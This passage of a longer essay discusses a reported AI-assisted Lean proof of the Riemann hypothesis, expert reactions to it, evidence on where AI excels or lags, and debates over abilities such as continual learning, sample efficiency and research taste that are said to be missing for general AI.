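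Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is below √*n* × ln(*n*)/(8π) for every *n* from 2,657 upwards. When *n* is a trillion, this limit is 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion, and the actual error is about 38,000.

Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to complex numbers, which have two coordinates. The same sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about primes. A zero is an input that makes a function equal 0. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* gives the example of *x* − 4, which has a zero at 4. The zeta function has zeros at the negative even numbers and infinitely many others. Riemann thought that all the others had a first coordinate of exactly 1/2.

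Each of those zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripple's height grows roughly as *n*^σ, where σ is the zero's first coordinate. If every σ is 1/2, the errors stay close to √*n*, but a single zero with σ = 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors. Computers had checked the first ten trillion of the infinitely many zeros, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*.

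On 6 October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that no zero is more than 3/8 from Riemann's line, so σ is at most 7/8. Leaving out constants, this allows an error of about 32 billion in the count of primes up to a trillion, which is nearly as large as the count itself. The bound becomes useful for much larger numbers, and Aaronson says the result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

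### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge was unusually well qualified to guide the work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that he dreamed of solving this problem. His timeline of the work runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's announcement, to 16 November.

The proof comes from a method Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, you build a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, as (*x* − 4)³ is zero three times at *x* = 4. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If yours has degree 1,000 and is zero 20 times at each solution, there can be at most 50 solutions.

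This doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because you detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and you can't differentiate a whole number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right situation to apply them in. That led them to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of a repeated zero. Claude then suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, which means a million lifts when *X* is a trillion. Alpöge thought this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

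He wrote that Claude made dozens of such contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. This is one man's account, and his employer sells Claude, but if it is roughly right, Claude contributed much more than routine details under his direction.

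### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Lean depends on an exact definition of proof, which Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) credits to David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, as *B* follows from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A small program called the kernel can check such a list step by step, regardless of its length or author.

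A kernel doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one people care about. A careless or dishonest author could prove something easier and call it the Riemann hypothesis. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore compared Alpöge's statement with the definition already in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, and found that they matched exactly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they used two separate comparison tools. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume its conclusion.

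The kernel itself might have a bug, and Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. So the checkers ran the proof through several programs written by different people in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. One took under 28 minutes and another just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. All the programs accepted this proof, and the communities certified the result on 21 November. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a large family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

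The Clay institute still lists the problem as unsolved, because its million-dollar prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

People know far less about why the proof works. Alpöge withheld Claude's explanation in ordinary language, saying it ran to over 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length at 60,000. Alessandro Masullo, who has worked on a different proof for almost twelve years without AI, has an unfinished draft of 940 pages. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, have found possible problems in it.

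Nobody can say yet how original Claude's ideas were. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof combined things that people had toyed with, while the new one seemed to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell whether the new proof was a conceptual breakthrough or a very elaborate use of existing techniques. The earlier proof may indicate how quickly mathematicians will find out. It was 49 pages long, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

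### What people made of it

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the proof shows that superintelligence is arriving. He argues that the proof was intellectually harder than almost anything people do in other fields, so a lack of raw intelligence can't be what holds the models back in those fields, Hindustan Times reports. He expects the models to automate all of AI research soon.

Wang's argument depends on a single scale of difficulty, where anyone who can do the hardest task can do the rest after picking up some local knowledge. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, attacked this assumption in a reply to Elon Musk, who had also announced superintelligence. In the post, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. He added that robots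 can't match an eight-year-old. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That's a fair point, but driving is still easy for people and has been very hard for machines, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything "you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. He also argued that the result answers the suspicion that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had been naming this problem in advance as a warning sign for thirty years.

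*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Marcus stressed how much the result depended on Lean and on Mathlib, two million lines of mathematics that many people wrote over several years. He said medicine and business have no equivalent. The closest comparison he could think of was Deep Blue, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't generalise.

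Marcus is right about the guidance and right that Lean is rare. His comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker, because Claude can do far more than mathematics. Brute force also can't have found the proof, because there are too many possible paths to try them all. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps complete the proof, so something had to choose well among the valid steps.

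Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree on the main point, that the method works where an answer can be tested. They disagree about how much of the world allows such tests.

Aaronson took the proof as a reason to be humble about forecasts. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. His title makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", a 2021 description of language models as systems that repeat patterns without understanding them. He bet that the proof would stand, saying that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. He also expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

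Philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that until then the result lacks what makes a proof valuable. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), they argue that mathematicians have historically been able to grasp, share and check proofs without relying on anyone's word. Alpöge's code is plainly a proof by Hilbert's definition, but by theirs it is at best the raw material for one. "Empty" seems too strong, though, because their definition has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have hundreds of results that assume it is, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that the proof confirms them all at once.

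Their distinction is still useful for judging AI, because explaining an argument is also an intellectual skill. Claude's 60,000 pages suggest that it was far worse at explaining this proof than at finding it.

### The other results of 2026

One famous result can't settle the doubt about selection, even if people named that result in advance. The rest of the year's results are better evidence.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. According to Understanding AI, it was the first somewhat famous problem a language model had settled. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. There was a dispute over how much the solution drew on the work of mathematicians pursuing a rival proof. In October the company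 released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 and Superinteressante 377, perhaps because they counted different things. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed without any outside force.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, so AI companies did not choose the list. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The record for a single year had been four.

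The count is also evidence against the suspicion that AI is mostly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A machine might find a counterexample by trying enough candidates, since a single number can refute a claim about all numbers. How often a problem is mentioned measures its fame better than its difficulty, and 68 of the top 100 are still open, but it is no longer plausible that the companies were just lucky in their choice of problems.

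### The record outside mathematics

The record on software is also strong, though less so than it looks from the headline figures. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the time a task takes a human rises. The headline horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and it had reached at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If a model had a 50% chance at 16 hours and an 80% chance at three hours, the curve would put its failure rate at 9% on one-hour tasks and 76% on 64-hour tasks.

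OpenAI's figures for its own research are lower. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The hypothetical curve above would give about 80% for tasks of that length. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and the models differ, but one would expect a gap in this direction if METR's tasks come with clearer instructions than real ones. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

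Judging research seems to be harder still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, so even the best model may have been guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with models released while AI was solving famous problems, and they did no better. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

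Forecasting also takes judgement, and AI systems have caught up with people at it. They could not have trained on the answers, because the events had not happened yet. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

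AI is further behind in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a much higher success rate, 96%, for a humanoid using the company's specialised models to pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. That was a proof of concept on one kind of job, and people would still have to deal with a failure in every 25 attempts.

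LeCun's example of driving is more complicated than his post suggests. He used the standard of Level 5, which means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage, and no car does that. But Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human crash rates in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. So the system appears to drive more safely than people within the areas it serves. It can't drive to a farm in an unfamiliar country, as many careful drivers could.

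### Two explanations for the unevenness

Yudkowsky and Marcus both point to the role of checking. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and Lean provides it with almost no effort and without mistakes. A model can therefore practise on millions of problems without anyone marking them.

Checking also helps while the model is working. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of producing a flawless proof is less than one in 10^45. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, the model can retry it and finish the proof in about 1,100 attempted steps. This helps explain how a proof of 17 million lines is possible, although the model still has to choose steps worth trying. In medicine or contract negotiation, nobody can reject a bad step that quickly, so errors build up.

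The other explanation is that the systems lack some general ability that people have, and that enormous amounts of practice hide the lack in a few fields. The two explanations predict different things:

| Observation to look for | If checking explains the unevenness | If a general ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A field gets a cheap, reliable checker | Models soon do well across the whole field | Models do well on problems like those they practised, and badly on the rest |
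| A new kind of task has a clear test of success | Models do nearly as well as on familiar tasks | Models do much worse than on familiar tasks |
| A task has no clear test, but people have written a lot about it | Models do badly | Models may do well, if the cases are familiar |

Much of the evidence suggests that AI does better on tasks where the results can be checked. Claude could find a proof, which Lean could check, but couldn't explain it well, and Lean can't check explanations. The models are bad at choosing between research proposals, and there is no quick test for those choices. Past forecasting questions have known answers, so developers have plenty of material for training and testing, even though forecasting looks like a matter of judgement. The ARC games had clear goals and rules that no model had seen, and the best models eventually solved them, at least when they could remember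 their own reasoning.

Other results fit this pattern less well. Code is easy to test compared with most work, yet OpenAI's agents did far worse at writing code to serve models than at monitoring training runs. Perhaps tests miss much of what such code must do, in which case less of programming is checkable than people assume. Language models are also good at answering legal questions, though no program can certify their answers. They learned to do this from people's writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Self-driving cars had a clear measure of failure from the start, but they still took many years to develop and worked only in a restricted area. Crashes do too much harm to serve as routine tests, so checks have to be fast and repeatable without much harm or expense, as well as clear.

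The range of things that can be checked isn't fixed either. Until recently, a person had to translate a proof into Lean by hand, which took about 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) assumes that a research paper takes 20 times as long per page, so OpenAI's 166-page proof would have needed 132,800 hours. OpenAI translated it in 17 hours. Most research mathematics was therefore checkable in principle long before AI made it practical to check. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument, but only up to a point, because mathematicians had already defined their terms exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of, for example, a good contract.

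Both explanations may be partly true. Current models depend heavily on automatic checkers because they need so much practice. A learner who needed only a few dozen examples would depend on them less, because a teacher could mark that many by hand. One could test this with the safety proposals by giving a model as many marked examples as a new researcher sees in a year, then trying it on fresh pairs from a different part of the field. If it improved as much as the researcher, the problem would be a shortage of marked work, but if it improved only on proposals like the ones it had seen, something more general would be missing.

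The answer matters most for AI research itself, which is partly checkable. A computer can determine in hours or days whether a change makes training cheaper. Deciding whether a line of research is worth two years of work is much more like the choices in *TASTE*. If Yudkowsky is right, answering the first kind of question is enough to make AI improve very fast, even while models remain bad at answering the second.

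## The abilities said to be missing

Most AI researchers seem to think the field needs at least one more big idea. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

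Two people could expect the same future and give opposite answers to this question if one regards reasoning models as a new approach and the other regards them as more scaling. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, just over half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. That survey was much smaller and used a different question, so the two figures don't show that opinion has changed.

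Neither result identifies the missing idea, and some people admit that they can't identify it either. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) says, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." It suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as what might be missing, but calls them all debatable.

### Ten abilities and two scores

The most systematic list is in *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 others, including Marcus. They took it from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. Adam Khoja, who had worked on the definition, then judged with Hiscott how hard each gap would be to close (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025).

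| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What closing the gap would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little or nothing |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nothing |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Routine work, mostly on vision |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Routine work |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | A breakthrough |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Routine work on made-up facts |
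| Vision | 0 | 4 | Routine work |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Routine work |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Routine work |

By "breakthrough" Khoja and Hiscott meant something about as big as the first reasoning models, not as big as the Transformer.

The tests measure what a well-educated adult can do, so GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The list of tested abilities also omits six physical or sensory ones from a standard list of sixteen, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, so a machine with no sense of touch could score 100%.

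Others object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed would earn nine points for it even if it could remember nothing from one session to the next. One remedy is an average that penalizes low scores more heavily. If you take the square root of each of GPT-5's ten scores (as fractions), average the roots and square the result, you get 49% instead of 57%. If you multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, you get zero, because one score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of such averages, and *Coherence based measure of AGI*, a summary of the proposal, gives GPT-5 about 24%. The right penalty depends on whether other abilities can make up for the missing one, which none of these formulas measures.

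In August 2026 the definition's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja has since written in a note on the article that newer models made him more confident in his forecast, which gave even odds of a 95% score by the end of 2028.

### Learning on the job

The zero in the table is for continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release without losing earlier skills. In one test question, the system must name someone it met the day before. When GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman listed the inability to "continuously learn" among its faults, according to the newspaper article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025).

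In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the problem by comparing how people have to train a language model for a job to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student tries once and is sent away at the first mistake, and the next one gets written notes on what went wrong. No student would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

Engineers can't simply keep training a network, because new training tends to overwrite old skills. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, then to add two, and it soon forgot how to add one. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early pair to about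 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a far simpler network. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented this decline.

For now, developers mostly rely on notes and very long inputs to make up for models' lack of long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "contortion", in which strong working memory hides the gap, and they doubt that it can cope with weeks of accumulated material. An input of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, though they don't need to remember all of it.

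Other researchers are trying to change a model's parameters after release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes and train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without the passage, compared with about 33% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

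The gap has narrowed for tasks that take hours. The best models now solve almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games when their software preserves their earlier reasoning. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* observes that with GPT-6 Astra, "the learning dies with the run". A convincing test would put a model and a new employee in the same job for six months. If the model improved as much as the employee, remembered corrections it had been given once, and kept its old skills, the gap would be closed. It wouldn't matter for performance whether the memories were in its parameters or in a file.

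### Learning from less

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to learn the same thing. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 110,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

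This ratio exaggerates the difference, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and several programming languages, which no 13-year-old has. In their 2023 report on the competition, Warstadt and colleagues found that the winning models, trained on at most 100 million words, beat some models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding. So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn how sentences work, although it may still need them for everything else.

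Children also take in far more than words. In 2024 LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, roughly 50 times the text used to train the largest models of the time. However, most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason.

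The ratio also leaves out what evolution built into the child. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that language models start out as blank slates in ways that people don't. On that view, the right comparison is between how quickly a trained model and an adult learn something new.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives learning to drive in a few dozen hours and learning a new job as examples of human "sample efficiency", and suggests that the term may be a crude label for several abilities. Progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 levels, but driving systems still need far more practice than a teenager. A better test would give people and models the same hours of practice on full-length commercial video games released after the models were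 trained. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by next year, but he didn't say how much practice it would need.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model good enough for planning in physical surroundings, and that text can't supply one. In 2022 he gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, but GPT-4 could explain it a year later.

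He had better evidence in IntPhys 2, a 2025 Meta test in which models watch videos, some of them physically impossible, and judge how plausible they are. People find the test easy, but Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance.

Alaswad and colleagues argue that nothing in next-token prediction forces a model to keep track of causes, though it may learn some anyway. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. A learner that only watches can easily mistake a predictor for a cause, while one that acts can push the needle and see whether a storm follows. Zhu is more optimistic, because text contains so many descriptions of actions and their consequences that predicting it can teach a model a good deal about both. The networks that gave good taxi directions from an impossible map of Manhattan suggest that this knowledge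 can be less sound than it looks.

LeCun proposes training on video without predicting every pixel, because details such as the position of each leaf on a tree are unnecessary. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in June 2025, hides part of a video and predicts a compressed description of the missing part. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the system starts with a picture of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, makes the first movement of the best sequence, and then looks again. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

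Language models have also proved useful for controlling bodies. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, by Burry, Clark and colleagues, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that explores three-dimensional worlds and is built on the language model Gemini. That counts against LeCun's stronger claim that language models are the wrong place to start. His weaker claim, that they lack something physical, looks right for now, given how often even the best one failed with a simulated humanoid. A robot would close this gap if it could cook a meal in a stranger's kitchen with no more instruction than a guest would need.

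### Programs and rules

Chollet thinks that networks are good at recognising things but bad at exact abstraction, and that searching for programs would fix this. For the puzzle in which colours fall to the bottom of a grid, the abstraction is a few lines of code that work on a grid of any size. Finding them is hard because the number of possible programs multiplies with each step. With 50 possible operations at each of eight steps, there are 39 trillion programs. If a network can narrow the choice to five at each step, there are about 390,000, which a computer can easily try. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this combination of networks and program search.

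In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt tried a crude version of this. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that produced the right grids for the examples. This solved about half of the public puzzles he tried, far more than the model could solve by answering directly. Current models do something similar without being told to. Forrester reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own Python libraries in the middle of ARC-AGI-3 games. So Chollet was largely right about the value of programs, but ordinary language models learned to write them.

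Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to symbols. He argues in R&D World that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model uses one method for everything. His evidence is that models still make elementary mistakes, such as drawing five hands when asked for three.

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, is a hybrid. A symbolic program deduced everything it could from a diagram. When it got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point or line, and the program tried again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the previous best method. Yet in 2025 language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while reasoning in ordinary language. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026,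 is written in Lean, a fully symbolic language.

Marcus can fairly count Lean as a point in his favour. But if a language model can write and use whatever symbolic tools it needs, his proposal and Chollet's no longer require a breakthrough. Marcus and Chollet could still ask for a system that builds a library of abstractions and reuses them months later on unrelated problems. Astra's libraries last only as long as the game, so this part of the gap may be a lack of continual learning.

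### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has joined Marcus in criticising language models. This may not be much of a change of heart, though Marcus presented it to an audience as one. In the essay, Sutton warned researchers against building in human knowledge, and a model trained on nearly everything people have written takes in an enormous amount of it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn continuously from the results of their own actions, with goals based on measurements of the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate over months instead of from people's opinions of its advice. Their best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

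Clark's history of the field is the obvious reply. He recalls that in 2017 most people were betting on agents trained from scratch on increasingly hard tasks. These agents became superhuman at the games they practised but didn't gain general abilities. Models trained on human text did much better, and developers are now also training them through experience. Amodei thinks the difference between how humans and machines learn is an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

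Reinforcement learning has already produced much of the recent progress, so Sutton's idea is partly in use. But people still choose most of the tasks, and the systems stop learning when they are released. An agent that started with no human text and became competent at a wide range of unrelated tasks would vindicate his full proposal. However, the proposal concerns how to build intelligence more than what a finished system can do, so a machine might never pass that test and still lack no ability.

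### Choosing problems worth solving

In an essay quoted in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. The models' near-random choices between safety proposals support his view. OpenAI's researchers also complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before scaling it up (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026).

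Judgement of this kind is hard to train because it can take so long to find out whether it was right. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre but kept the orbits circular. His model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, until Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses decades later. In the meantime, a training program that rewarded accuracy would have rejected the better idea.

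One remedy is to show a model thousands of old research proposals whose outcomes are known and reward it for picking those that proved fruitful. Old proposals are also the natural test, provided the model has read nothing written since. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests seeing how quickly an AI that knew only texts up to 1700 could discover general relativity. That is rather harsh, since Einstein had two more centuries of physics and geometry to work with. A cutoff of 1911 would be fairer, and the model should have to identify gravity as the problem to work on without being told.

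### How earlier lists have fared

In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of common sense made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The machine has to identify whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. By 2019 language models got about 90% of these right, but few people thought the models had acquired common sense.

In 2016, Lake, Ullman and colleagues published a broader list in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They wanted machines with an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, an understanding of causes, and the ability to build new concepts out of old ones and to learn how to learn. Their main example was the Atari game Frostbite, which a DeepMind network had practised for 924 hours and the people it was compared with for two. Five years later, the system EfficientZero slightly exceeded the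 human score on a typical Atari game after two hours of practice. It did this by learning a model of each game and planning with it, much as the paper had recommended. The language model GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, a form of learning to learn, without being specially designed to do so.

These lists named real weaknesses but were often wrong about what would fix them. Models also tended to pass the tests before they fully had the abilities being tested. A more recent list, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, claims that language models have made no progress on any of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. That is no longer believable for planning, because agents now work for hours towards a goal, or for generalisation, because models now solve games they have never seen.

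Among the gaps in the Hendrycks table, those in visual puzzles and on-the-spot reasoning have probably narrowed most since 2025, judging by the ARC results. Models have improved less at avoiding made-up facts. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led on most tests in spring 2026 but was more likely than its competitors to give a wrong answer confidently. Models have improved least at learning over months and at choosing which problems to work on.

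### Whether people have to find the missing piece

Amodei doubts that anything is missing. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, he says he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, progress depends on a few things, chiefly computing power, good data, long enough training and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. Clever techniques matter much less. If so, continual learning might come from longer inputs and ordinary training. The hypothesis has held up well so far, though Amodei runs a company that needs investors to believe it.

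Patel used to be one of the best-known critics of this optimism, because AI lacked continual learning. In November 2026 he announced that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks the gap is real, and calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he now expects AI to do the research that closes the gap.

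Patel's argument starts with mathematics, where AI solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions. He thinks AI research suits such a system even better. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can measure both. Many advances also combined existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. A narrow system that kept trying such combinations could therefore find the methods that make its successors general. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

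The companies' reports support the first part of this argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Clark, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

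The reports are less helpful on whether AI can have the important ideas. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models very different in nature.

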